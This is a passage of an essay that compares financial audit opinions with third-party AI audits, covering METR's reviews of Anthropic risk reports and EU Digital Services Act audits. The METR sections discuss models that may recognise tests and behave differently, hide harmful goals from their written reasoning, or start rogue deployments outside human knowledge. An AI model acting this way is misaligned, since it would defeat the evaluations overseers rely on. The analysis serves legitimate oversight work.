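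Disclaimers fit the Act less well, because it has no provision for an auditor who cannot tell whether the developer complied. The Act also requires a description of the audit's methods, but the PCAOB tells disclaiming auditors not to identify the procedures they performed, because a list of completed work may overshadow the disclaimer. An auditor in Illinois would presumably have to follow the Act and display the disclaimer prominently.

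### Paragraphs that leave the verdict unchanged

Auditors sometimes need to warn readers about something that is not a failure to meet the criteria. The IAASB's *ISA 706 (Revised)* provides the "emphasis of matter" paragraph, which draws attention to something the company has already disclosed that is fundamental to understanding the accounts. If Northfield disclosed that it tested its safeguards only in English and Mandarin, the auditor could repeat this prominently and still give a clean opinion. An "other matter" paragraph covers something the company did not present or disclose that helps readers understand the audit, for example that a different firm audited Northfield the year before.

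An emphasis paragraph cannot replace a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, according to the standard's guidance as reproduced in Masomo Msingi's *Emphasis of Matter Paragraphs and Other Matter Paragraphs*. If Northfield had claimed to block requests in every language, the auditor would need to issue a modified opinion because of the weak results in Swahili, however prominently it described them elsewhere. The Center for Audit Quality's *Auditor Reporting COVID 19 Considerations* (2020) notes that auditors of American public companies have not used emphasis paragraphs widely.

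Going-concern paragraphs deal with the future. Most companies prepare their accounts on the assumption that they will stay in business, and auditors must consider whether events cast significant doubt on it. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025) calls this doubt a "material uncertainty". If the company discloses it adequately, the opinion stays unmodified and the auditor describes the uncertainty in a separate section. If not, the auditor must give a qualified or adverse opinion. If the assumption is inappropriate, for example because the company is about to close, the opinion must be adverse.

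The revised standard also makes auditors include a going-concern section when they find no material uncertainty, and state that their conclusion is not a guarantee. It applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. IAASB (2025) presents the revision as a response to corporate failures that raised questions about auditors' responsibilities.

An AI auditor could use a similar paragraph when safeguards have worked so far but may not keep working. Suppose Northfield's safeguards worked throughout 2028, but Northfield plans to release a much more capable model with the same filters in March 2029. The auditor could give a clean opinion on 2028 and add a section on the material uncertainty about 2029. As in accounting, Northfield would keep its clean opinion only if it disclosed the problem itself, which gives it a good reason to disclose it.

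Financial auditors know the common signs that a company may fail, such as unpaid creditors or loans it cannot renew. AI auditors have no comparable list, and models change so quickly that most frontier developers might deserve a similar warning every year. Readers would then learn little from it.

Key audit matters (critical audit matters in the US) are the issues the auditor judged most significant in the audit. The auditor describes each one but gives no separate opinion on it. At Northfield, an obvious candidate is the possibility that the models recognised the tests and behaved better than usual. The auditor could explain that the team compared test results with samples of real conversations, and why it found the comparison convincing. If the comparison was not convincing, the auditor would have too little evidence and would need to qualify the opinion or disclaim one.

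Unless the law requires it, ISA 705 prohibits a key audit matters section in a disclaimer of opinion, because discussing what went well could make the accounts look more credible than they are. The PCAOB does not require critical audit matters in a disclaimer or an adverse opinion.

### Materiality and pervasiveness in AI

Most misstatements in accounts are amounts of money, so an auditor can add $2 million of overstated inventory to $1 million of missing expenses and compare the total with the company's profit. An AI auditor may find a late test report, ten missing sign-offs and a 1.6% failure rate, which can't be added together because they have no common unit.

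Estimates of expected harm are too uncertain to settle much about how serious a finding is. Suppose a bypass makes an attack that would kill 100,000 people more likely, and experts put the added probability anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. The bypass then adds between 0.1 and 100 expected deaths. Two competent auditors could use that range to defend very different conclusions about how much the bypass matters.

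In accounting, the PCAOB describes materiality as involving both qualitative and quantitative judgements, including how significant an item is to the particular company. AI auditors could likewise set a separate threshold for each promise. At Northfield, any untested release might be material, while missing sign-offs might be material only above 2% of access requests. ISA 705 also requires auditors to consider whether several smaller problems are material together, which separate thresholds would not show.

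Counting controls can hide a severe flaw. If 39 of Northfield's 40 controls work, its success rate is 97.5%, even if the failed control lets anyone switch off the filters. The ISA 705 definition handles this case reasonably well, because the failure affects every product.

A severe flaw that really is confined to one product is harder to classify. Suppose that during the six-week filter failure, the laboratory service would have given any user working instructions for a biological weapon. Because the failure affected only one small service, the table leads to a qualified opinion, in which the auditor would report that the safeguards blocked help with biological weapons except in that service during those six weeks. Yet one malicious user of the service might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

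The American test seems to suit this case better, because the auditor judges whether the claim is fair as a whole, and one failure can make it unfair. A standard for AI audits could reach the same result by defining a problem as pervasive if it defeats the main purpose of the claim, however few products it affects.

That rule would produce more adverse opinions, perhaps too many. Skilled red-teamers may well find a way around most safeguards, and if every bypass they found led to an adverse opinion, readers could not tell a careful developer from a careless one. Northfield's criteria partly avoid this by allowing staff three days to close a bypass. But three days may be too long for a bypass that exposes a complete recipe, and an auditor who thinks so can object to the criteria but cannot report a breach of them.

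Accountants have found pervasiveness difficult too. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions ISA 705 (Revised and Redrafted)* lists the definition of "pervasive" among the more significant issues in a consultation that drew 47 comment letters.

General-purpose models add a problem that accountants rarely face, because other companies build the same model into their own products. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes a few suppliers whose models become components in millions of other systems. It warns that tests of a single component can miss faults that arise when components interact. Aerospace auditors, by contrast, test the whole system for such faults.

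A flaw that appears in one Northfield product may therefore exist in hundreds of products that Northfield does not run. Some flaws may also appear only in those other products, so the model could pass all of Northfield's own tests and still have them. For example, a customer's software might split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, send them to the model one at a time and assemble the answers.

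Auditors have few tested methods for finding such problems. Davis and colleagues found 58 documents on AI audits that consider how systems fit together, and nearly two-thirds of them proposed or conceptualised an approach instead of applying an existing one. General-purpose, generative and multimodal systems together accounted for only 29.3% of the documents. The researchers searched in November 2024, so they would have missed later work.

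An auditor should therefore require separate evidence that a flaw is contained, such as a list of every product that uses the faulty filter. The auditor does not always need to measure the full damage. In the ISA 705 example of the missing subsidiary, the auditor gives an adverse opinion without calculating the effects, because they clearly reach many parts of the accounts. Northfield's auditor could do the same after learning that every product uses the faulty filter. If nobody knows where the filter is used, the auditor has a confirmed failure but lacks evidence about its reach, a combination the table does not directly cover.

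ISA 705 also allows a disclaimer in "extremely rare" circumstances where the auditor has enough evidence on each of several uncertainties but can't judge their combined effect. These circumstances may be less rare in AI audits, where an auditor could understand a filter, an account check and a monitoring system separately and still not know whether an attacker could get past all three.

### Four ratings for AI systems

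The four ratings in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* use terms from financial auditing. Like the ISA 705 table, they distinguish a lack of access from a failure to meet expectations.

| Rating | Meaning | Nearest financial opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assessor had inadequate access. | Disclaimer |
| 2 | Access was adequate, but the system fell short of baseline expectations. | Adverse |
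| 3 | Access was adequate and the system met the baseline, without evidence that it met best practice. | Unmodified, against the baseline |
| 4 | Access was adequate and the system met best practice. | Unmodified, against stricter criteria |

Assessors interview the people who commissioned, designed, built and used the system, and collect material such as data, code and test results. They then grade dozens of items from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for the process the team followed and once for the outcome. The report gives a rating for each of five stages in the system's life and one for the system overall.

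The scheme has no equivalent of a qualified opinion. Because the weakest stage sets the overall rating, one inaccessible item can produce the same rating of 1 as a company's refusal to cooperate, and one badly handled item can produce the same 2 as widespread failure. Readers would have to check the rating for each stage to see the difference. Ratings 3 and 4 distinguish a merely acceptable system from one that follows best practice, which financial audit opinions do not do.

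The researchers tried the framework on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private company, which had already shut it down. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The researchers interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second. They found problems, including a lack of consultation with one system's intended users.

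These pilots provide very little evidence about the ratings, because the researchers published no final rating for either system. They also did not collect data, performance results or documentation from either one, so they could not properly assess outcomes. Both systems would probably have received a 1 on a plain reading of the framework's rules.

The pilots also suggest that "inadequate access" is too narrow a term for missing evidence. Staff turnover had left gaps in knowledge of both systems, and three successive teams had worked on the housing tool. An assessor with full access could not have recovered what former staff knew but never wrote down. ISA 705 covers this better, because its category of insufficient evidence includes destroyed records and badly timed audits as well as restrictions by management.

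The researchers also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, after a short presentation of the framework. Most thought the descriptions of the grades matched current practice. Two did not expect assessors to make many errors, but three thought errors could come from differences in assessors' skill or judgement, among other causes. One of those three warned that such errors could be "quite severe" for a high-risk system, and also thought the framework suited general-purpose AI less well. None of the experts rated a system, so the study can't show how often two assessors would choose the same rating.

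## Separate verdicts on a developer's claim and on its evidence

Suppose Northfield publishes a report in which it argues that its newest model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, because the model scored only 20% on a virology quiz. The auditor finds that most of the quiz's answer key is wrong, so the score is meaningless. The model may still be harmless, perhaps because it is too small to know much virology. If the attorney general asks, the auditor can say that the risk is low but must also say that Northfield has not shown it.

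Financial auditors can mostly avoid distinguishing a claim from its evidence in their opinions on company accounts, because a correct inventory figure is correct however the company arrived at it. Frontier developers, however, have begun to publish arguments in which they state a claim about risk, break it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. METR has reviewed several such reports from Anthropic since 2025 and gives separate verdicts on the claims and on the reasoning behind them.

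### Claim and argument

A reader should respond differently to each combination of the two verdicts:

| | Northfield's argument supports its claim | Northfield's argument does not support its claim |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor agrees that the risk is low | Rely on the claim for the models and period it covers. Northfield can reasonably use the same methods again. | Accept the conclusion for now, but find out what persuaded the auditor. Ask for a better argument before the next release. |
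| The auditor believes the risk is not low | Act on the risk. Ask what evidence Northfield lacked and whether it should have looked for it. | Act on the risk, and recheck any other claims that Northfield supported in the same way. |

A good argument can lead to a false conclusion because evidence about AI risk is seldom conclusive. Northfield might run 300 well-chosen tests, see no failures and report the results fairly, while a customer has found a bypass that the auditor knows about and Northfield does not. Northfield's conclusion would then be false, even though it reasoned well from what it knew.

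Readers can more easily overlook a bad argument for a true claim, because nothing has gone wrong. A company deciding whether to use the current model can reasonably go ahead. A regulator should worry more, because the faulty quiz would also have given a dangerous model a low score, and Northfield will probably use it again.

### The 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It was called a risk report because it described the level of risk rather than arguing that the risk met a level fixed in advance. METR therefore had to judge the estimate without a criterion to test it against.

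For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers saw unredacted drafts, an internal review and some test data. They also put questions to Anthropic and interviewed one employee to check some of the answers. They then assessed each major claim in three ways:

- adequacy of information, meaning whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly and included what it could easily share;
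- analytical rigour, meaning whether the reasoning supported the claim;
- agreement, meaning whether METR believed that evidence "in this report or from other sources" strongly supported the claim.

METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk, and judged the evidence for the main parts of the argument rigorous enough to support the conclusion. Its main reservation was that the model might recognise tests, or have harmful goals, without showing it in its written reasoning, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. For this reason, METR only "mostly" agreed with two of Anthropic's three supporting claims, but it thought the model's limited abilities and experience with earlier models made the problem less worrying. Its agreement about a newer version, Opus 4.1, was also based on information that Anthropic had redacted.

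The pilot belongs in the top left of the table, although the verdict on the claim was slightly unclear because METR called the risk "low" in its summary but endorsed "very low" in its ratings.

Anthropic also improved the argument during the review. An earlier version of METR's document listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine, some of them new. Readers got a better report, but METR's final verdict on the argument applied to a text that METR had helped to correct, so it is weaker evidence of how well Anthropic would have argued alone.

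### The March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic made a similar claim about a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. It said the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, the reviewers read the unredacted text and a draft internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

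METR agreed with the overall claim but rated the reasoning as having "significant issues". Its two major objections were that Anthropic had not examined closely enough whether the model behaved differently when it recognised a test, and had offered little convincing evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. The main evidence on those limits was a small survey of Anthropic's own staff.

METR's ratings of the supporting claims show how these objections affect the argument. METR agreed with Anthropic's claim that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals. But it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. Finding no evidence of these goals is reassuring only if the assessment could have found them, so METR's doubt about the second claim makes the first much weaker evidence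 that the model has no such goals.

METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of the model's abilities. Anthropic could not have included this evidence in a report published around the time of the model's release.

### The May 2026 review of automated research

Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 and all the weaker models it had made posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. METR's next review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, split more sharply than its previous one: it accepted this conclusion but found the evidence presented for it inadequate.

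Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability that the tests could no longer show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees could choose it whether they put the chance at 1% or 45%, so even a unanimous answer of "unlikely" could not establish that the risk was very low.

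Five of the 16 surveyed employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but pointed out that employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers, since one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

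One of the five participants never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review, then removed the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR published both versions and recommends the original.

The conclusion also did not fully follow from the survey. AI systems could greatly speed up AI research while humans still chose its direction, so ruling out full automation does not rule out a dangerous acceleration. Anthropic also assumed that AI research would be an early warning for other fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, and said it lacked the expertise in some of those fields to investigate deeply.

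METR's ratings locate the weak step:

| Step in Anthropic's argument | METR's view of the step | Analytical rigour |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields. | Agree | Significant issues |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now. | Uncertain | Significant issues |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low. | Agree | Significant issues |

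METR accepted where Anthropic started and where it ended, and doubted the step between them.

METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. It "would likely disagree" based on the original report's evidence alone. METR had run its own evaluations of the model, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was substantially automating any dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other internal results, which helped, but METR still needed the external evidence to call the risk very low.

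Invented numbers show how a claim can be true while its main evidence adds almost nothing. Suppose 2% of models like this one are dangerous, and a staff survey gives a reassuring result for 95% of the safe models and 80% of the dangerous ones. The chance that a model with a reassuring survey is dangerous is then

(0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 1.7%

The risk is low, but it was already 2% before the survey. If 30% of models in a later, more capable generation are dangerous, the same reassuring result lowers the chance that a given model is dangerous only to about 27%. A developer that took the first model's result as proof that the survey works could make a serious mistake with the next model.

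METR's agreement in May also does not show that Anthropic was justified in February, when nobody yet had months of public experience with the model. Whether it was justified then matters most to a regulator judging how the company makes release decisions. If a company uses a model only internally, there may never be any public experience to draw on.

### The reviews of the August 2026 report

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for cybersecurity readers, notes that in August Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low, after previously calling it "very low". The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows an argument with eight main claims. These include that the models probably do not have strong covert capabilities, that severe, unknown misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would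 probably stop much of the harm from other misalignment.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict in October. The reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

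Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training. Anthropic had argued that there were several layers of protection, so that one could fail without catastrophe. If the agreement rests mostly on one of those layers, a more capable model could undermine that agreement even if Anthropic's safeguards and training stayed the same.

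METR had much better access when it reviewed the report's other section on autonomous AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An auditor with the same views would have given a favourable answer if asked only about catastrophic risk, but could not have given a clean one if asked whether the models were still below the threshold.

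### METR's own findings on four developers

When METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, it started from a claim that Anthropic had chosen. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR started from its own question of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

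The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored those models. METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust. It expected the plausible robustness of these deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

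This conclusion describes what could plausibly happen and how far it could go, without giving a grade or an "agree" or "disagree". That is more informative than "low risk". A regulator could use the limit on robustness to decide which safeguards to demand, and METR could check that limit again in its next assessment.

The form also has drawbacks. METR gave an overall conclusion about the four companies and tried not to invite comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. A customer choosing between Google and OpenAI would learn little from it, and an Illinois auditor has to report on one named developer. METR had no developer's argument to review, so it also gave no verdict on whether each company had good grounds for its own view of the risk.

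In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for investigations of this type. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, says companies' safety claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove. She would rather outsiders form hypotheses about the risks, gather evidence and publish as much of it as they can, because a reader who sees only an evaluator's high-level judgement cannot tell whether the evaluator investigated well.

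The objection applies to "very low", which gives an auditor no number or event to test. It applies less to narrower claims in the same reports, such as one about whether all the survey's participants answered the question. METR caught the error in that claim because it was specific enough to check. So a developer's written argument can be worth auditing even when its main claim is vague, although the developer still chooses which questions to address.

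Evaluators' own arguments need the same scrutiny. METR freely published its conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders could not judge much of the case for those conclusions.

### Fitting the reviews to standard opinions

METR did not issue standard audit opinions, but its conclusions can be translated roughly:

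| Document | Nearest opinion on the risk claim | Nearest opinion on the developer's argument |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 pilot | Unmodified | Unmodified, with reservations that did not change the verdict |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 | Unmodified | Qualified |
| May 2026, automated research | Unmodified | Adverse |
| October 2026, misalignment | Disclaimer, accompanied by a best guess | Adverse |
| Frontier Risk Report | None, because METR reported its own findings | None |

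The March argument gets a qualified opinion because METR found important weaknesses but endorsed most of the supporting claims. The weakness in May was pervasive because the survey was the main support for the whole conclusion.

The May review also does not clearly distinguish an adverse opinion from a disclaimer. In the summary, METR says that on the original report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low, which sounds like an adverse opinion. Later, it says that without external evidence it would probably not have had enough evidence to fully agree, which is closer to a disclaimer. The later wording fits the survey better, because answers below 50% do not show that the risk was high.

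The October 2026 review is harder to classify. A financial auditor who disclaims an opinion would not add a best guess, because readers might mistake it for assurance. But an attorney general deciding whether to act urgently would want to know that the reviewers thought the risk was probably low. An AI auditor could reasonably include such a judgement if it appears outside the formal opinion and the auditor explains how little evidence supports it.

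An auditor can reasonably use evidence that the developer did not present. Financial auditors do this routinely, for example by asking a bank to confirm a company's balance. But if the bank confirms the figure, the auditor's opinion on the accounts stays clean even if the company's own bookkeeping could not have supported it. The opinion has no place for the finding METR made in May, that the conclusion was right but the developer's own case for it was not good enough.

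American financial auditing has a partial precedent for separate verdicts. Auditors of larger public companies give one opinion on the accounts and another on internal controls over financial reporting. The accounts can get a clean opinion while the controls get an adverse one, usually because the auditor or the company caught errors that the controls had missed. Investors then know that this year's figures are fair but that next year's might not be. AI auditors could give separate opinions on a risk and on the developer's argument about it for much the same reason.

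### How a headline or single grade hides the difference

In the May review, METR agreed that Anthropic's risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. A customer who saw only the first verdict might assume that METR had endorsed Anthropic's methods, while one who saw only the second might assume that METR thought the model was dangerous.

A short summary can include both verdicts. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) did so in October with the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low." ABC News (2026) based its headline, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, on METR's November findings about the pace of research. That was a fair choice of news, but someone who read only the headline would not learn that METR had also judged the catastrophic risk to be low.

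A single grade would be worse because readers couldn't recover the two verdicts from it. If the grade reflected only the verdict on the claim, the May review would look as favourable as the pilot. If it reflected the weaker of the two verdicts, a harmless model with a poor risk report could receive the same grade as a dangerous one.

METR's three ratings avoid most of this, but they don't show how much METR's agreement depended on outside evidence. The March review and the updated May review give the overall risk claim the same ratings: significant issues in rigour, sufficient information, and agreement. Yet without outside evidence, METR would have been less confident in March and would probably have disagreed in May. The "sufficient" information rating does not show this difference because it means that Anthropic presented its evidence clearly, not that the evidence was strong.

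The rating for rigour also depends on the conclusion. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the developer's main conclusion, so a bad argument can get a milder rating when outside evidence supports its conclusion. METR acknowledged in May that it would have classed some issues as critical without such evidence, unless Anthropic had responded with enough further evidence.

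Auditors could fix this by first rating the developer's argument on only the evidence the developer presented, and then giving their own view of the claim based on all the evidence. For the model with the faulty quiz, Northfield's auditor could write: "In our opinion, the risk that this model would help someone build a biological weapon was low at the end of 2028. Northfield's report does not establish this, because the quiz it relies on is unsound. We based our opinion on our own tests." The attorney general could then leave the model on sale and require Northfield to replace the quiz before it releases another model.

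## Combining many findings into one overall opinion

An auditor who gives a separate conclusion on each promise or claim can end up with dozens of them. Most readers want one answer, so someone has to decide how to combine them. Financial auditors do this by judging whether a problem is pervasive. The European Union instead wrote a fixed rule for audits of large online platforms, and the published results show how it works in practice.

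### The Digital Services Act rule

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Services that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) tells auditors how to report. For each obligation in the law, the auditor chooses one of three conclusions:

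- "positive", if the service complied;
- "positive with comments", if the service complied but the auditor has remarks on the company's benchmarks, or recommends improvements that do not substantively affect the conclusion;
- "negative", if the service did not comply.

Auditors must give all three at reasonable assurance. An auditor who cannot reach that level must explain why and may not give limited assurance instead. The DSA scheme therefore fixes the level of assurance and grades only the findings.

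The overall opinion follows mechanically from the individual conclusions. It is positive if every conclusion is positive, positive with comments if at least one conclusion has comments and none is negative, and negative if any conclusion is negative. Voluntary codes of conduct get their own opinions, so breaking a code does not affect the overall opinion.

Auditors under the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply a materiality threshold when they decide whether a breach warrants a negative opinion on one obligation. They have no second threshold for deciding whether that obligation matters to the service as a whole, so a single negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative, just as if the service had broken every rule. A financial auditor who finds one contained problem can instead approve the accounts "except for" that problem.

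### Results from two audit cycles

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the conclusions from both completed audit cycles. KPMG audits some of the platforms, including TikTok, so some of those conclusions are its own.

| | Reports from 2024 | Reports from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services in the count | 19 | 23 |
| Positive conclusions on obligations | 72% | 79% |
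| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 (84%) | 19 (83%) |

The percentages for obligations add up to 100, so they appear to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. In the second cycle, 21 services received an overall opinion. Stripchat's was positive, Snapchat's was positive with comments, and the other 19 were negative. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

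The share of negative conclusions almost halved between the cycles, but the overall opinions hardly changed. The average also hid increases on individual provisions. The share of negative conclusions on Article 16(5), which requires platforms to tell people their decisions about reported content and how to challenge them, rose from 15% to 43% over the same period.

Auditors have applied the rule less mechanically than its text suggests. X had no negative conclusion on any obligation, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram responded to the same difficulty by giving no overall opinion. The regulation allows an auditor to give no overall opinion, but it makes an overall opinion negative only when the conclusion on at least one obligation is negative.

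Reports from the third cycle began to appear in late 2026. On 1 December, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) noted that some were still unpublished, so there is no reliable overall count yet. In one early result, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. One such rating is enough to make the overall opinion negative.

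These audits will also be harder to pass. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* lists new rules on researchers' access to data, guidelines on protecting minors, and a code of conduct on disinformation among the additions to the third audit cycle. Auditors give a separate opinion on the code, but the rules and guidelines can affect the main opinion.

The scheme will soon cover ChatGPT, a general-purpose AI product that the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the additional obligations (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). Under the regulation's timetable, the first audit report would be due around the end of 2027.

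### Google's five services

Google has five services under the DSA: Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) describes the results of its second audit, by the accounting firm EY. EY examined 352 obligations across the five services and found that Google had met 331 of them, or 94%. It gave 305 positive conclusions, 26 positive conclusions with comments and 21 negative conclusions. Every service had at least one negative conclusion, so all five overall opinions were negative.

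Negative conclusions count the same in the overall opinion, whether the problem was small or widespread. EY checked 30 of the decisions that Maps, Play and Shopping had sent to people who reported content, and two did not explain how to challenge the decision. One Shopping policy lacked a concise summary. Other problems were more widespread. For example, YouTube had not published 24 of its 33 sets of terms in every official EU language.

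EY generally gave a negative conclusion when the error rate was above 5% or a control worked for less than 95% of the year. Two errors in a sample of 30 (6.7%) exceed the 5% limit, but one (3.3%) does not. If the true error rate was 3%, a random sample of 30 would still contain two or more errors about 23% of the time, so an auditor who applied the limit directly to the sample would often fail a service that deserved to pass. When an obligation has few cases, one error is enough to exceed the limit. Maps, Play and Shopping each received a negative conclusion because one of four notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports get priority, was handled late. Google describes it as a single notice with a single technical cause, so one late response seems to have produced all three negative conclusions.

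Google had fixed 18 of the 21 problems by the time it published its report, including 11 during the audit year. None of the ten negative conclusions that Google discusses in detail concerns Search, so the negative opinion on Search must have rested entirely on problems that Google had already fixed. KPMG found that some other auditors had a category for "positive with comments but remediated during audit period". Search might have avoided a negative opinion from one of those auditors on the same facts.

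Google objects that this "binary standard" prevents an accurate view of how far each service complies. The objection is largely right, though Google has an obvious interest in making it. EY itself drew finer distinctions than the official ones. Its tables separate "partial noncompliance ('except for')" from "noncompliance ('adverse')". Google details ten negative conclusions, and EY worded all of them as compliance in all material respects with a stated exception. In a financial audit, such wording would usually accompany a qualified opinion.

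Like any simple count, Google's preferred figure of 94% doesn't account for how serious the failures are, so a company could reach it with 21 trivial failures or 21 dangerous ones.

### Why a clean result is so rare

Google's services had an average of about 70 obligations each. If a service has a 94% chance of passing each one, and the results are independent, its chance of passing them all is

0.94⁷⁰ ≈ 0.013, or about 1.3%

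The average service would fail about four obligations, and roughly one service in 76 would have no negative conclusion. For an even chance of a clean result, a service would need a 99% chance of passing each obligation. For a 90% chance of a clean result, it would need about a 99.85% chance of passing each one.

This explains why the improvement between the two cycles barely showed in the overall opinions. The chance of passing all of 70 independent obligations would be about 0.03% at the first cycle's failure rate of 11%, and about 1.3% at a rate of 6%. Almost all the companies could therefore still receive a negative opinion after cutting their failures nearly in half.

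A service's chance of a clean opinion depends on how many obligations it has as well as how well it complies. Many of the DSA's rules for platforms do not apply to search engines, and Google's tables list only about 40 audited obligations for Search. If the chance of passing each obligation is 94%, a service with 40 obligations has about an 8% chance of a clean opinion, while one with 78, roughly the average for Google's other four services, has less than a 1% chance. ChatGPT, as a designated search engine, may therefore be more likely to get a clean opinion than a social network that complies equally well.

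Independence is a simplification, because failures tend to come in groups. A company with a poor system for handling complaints may break several rules about complaints at once, and Google's late notice caused failures at three services. If the 70 obligations fell into ten groups of seven that always passed or failed together, the chance of a clean result would rise to 0.94¹⁰, or 54%. Some companies are also more careful than others in general. In the second cycle, when 94% of all conclusions were at least positive with comments, three of the 23 services (Stripchat, Snapchat and X), or 13%, had no negative conclusion. That is about ten times the rate expected under independence, although three services are too few to estimate the rate well.

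Differences in difficulty have the opposite effect, lowering the chance of passing every obligation. Suppose 60 obligations are easy, with a 99% chance of passing each, and ten are hard, with a 64% chance. The average is still 94%, but the chance of passing all 70 falls to about 0.6% if the results are independent. The calculation therefore helps explain why clean opinions are scarce when the list of obligations is long, but it is not a reliable forecast for any one company.

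### What "positive" meant on systemic risk

Articles 34 and 35 contain the DSA obligations most important for comparison with AI audits. They require each service to assess the systemic risks it creates, such as harm to elections or children, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Frontier developers make similar promises in their safety frameworks.

Few services failed these obligations. KPMG's second-cycle figures for the duty to mitigate risks are 30% positive, 43% positive with comments, 9% negative and 17% with no conclusion, often because of open investigations. All five Google services received "positive with comments" on both assessing and mitigating risk.

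For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel read most of the first-cycle reports and found that auditors had mainly checked procedures. In its audit of YouTube, for example, EY inspected the criteria and thresholds the company used to score each risk, but its report does not make clear whether EY questioned them or reached its own view of the risks. EY also declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn. A reader could easily assume that a positive conclusion on risk covered the recommendation algorithms, which are a major source of that risk.

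Auditors also relied on standards that the platforms had set. Under the regulation, they must define their criteria "on the basis of" information that includes the company's own benchmarks. EY agreed in its contract for the Facebook audit not to give opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case in which EY challenged Meta's reading of the law. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the person for 24 hours in the country concerned.

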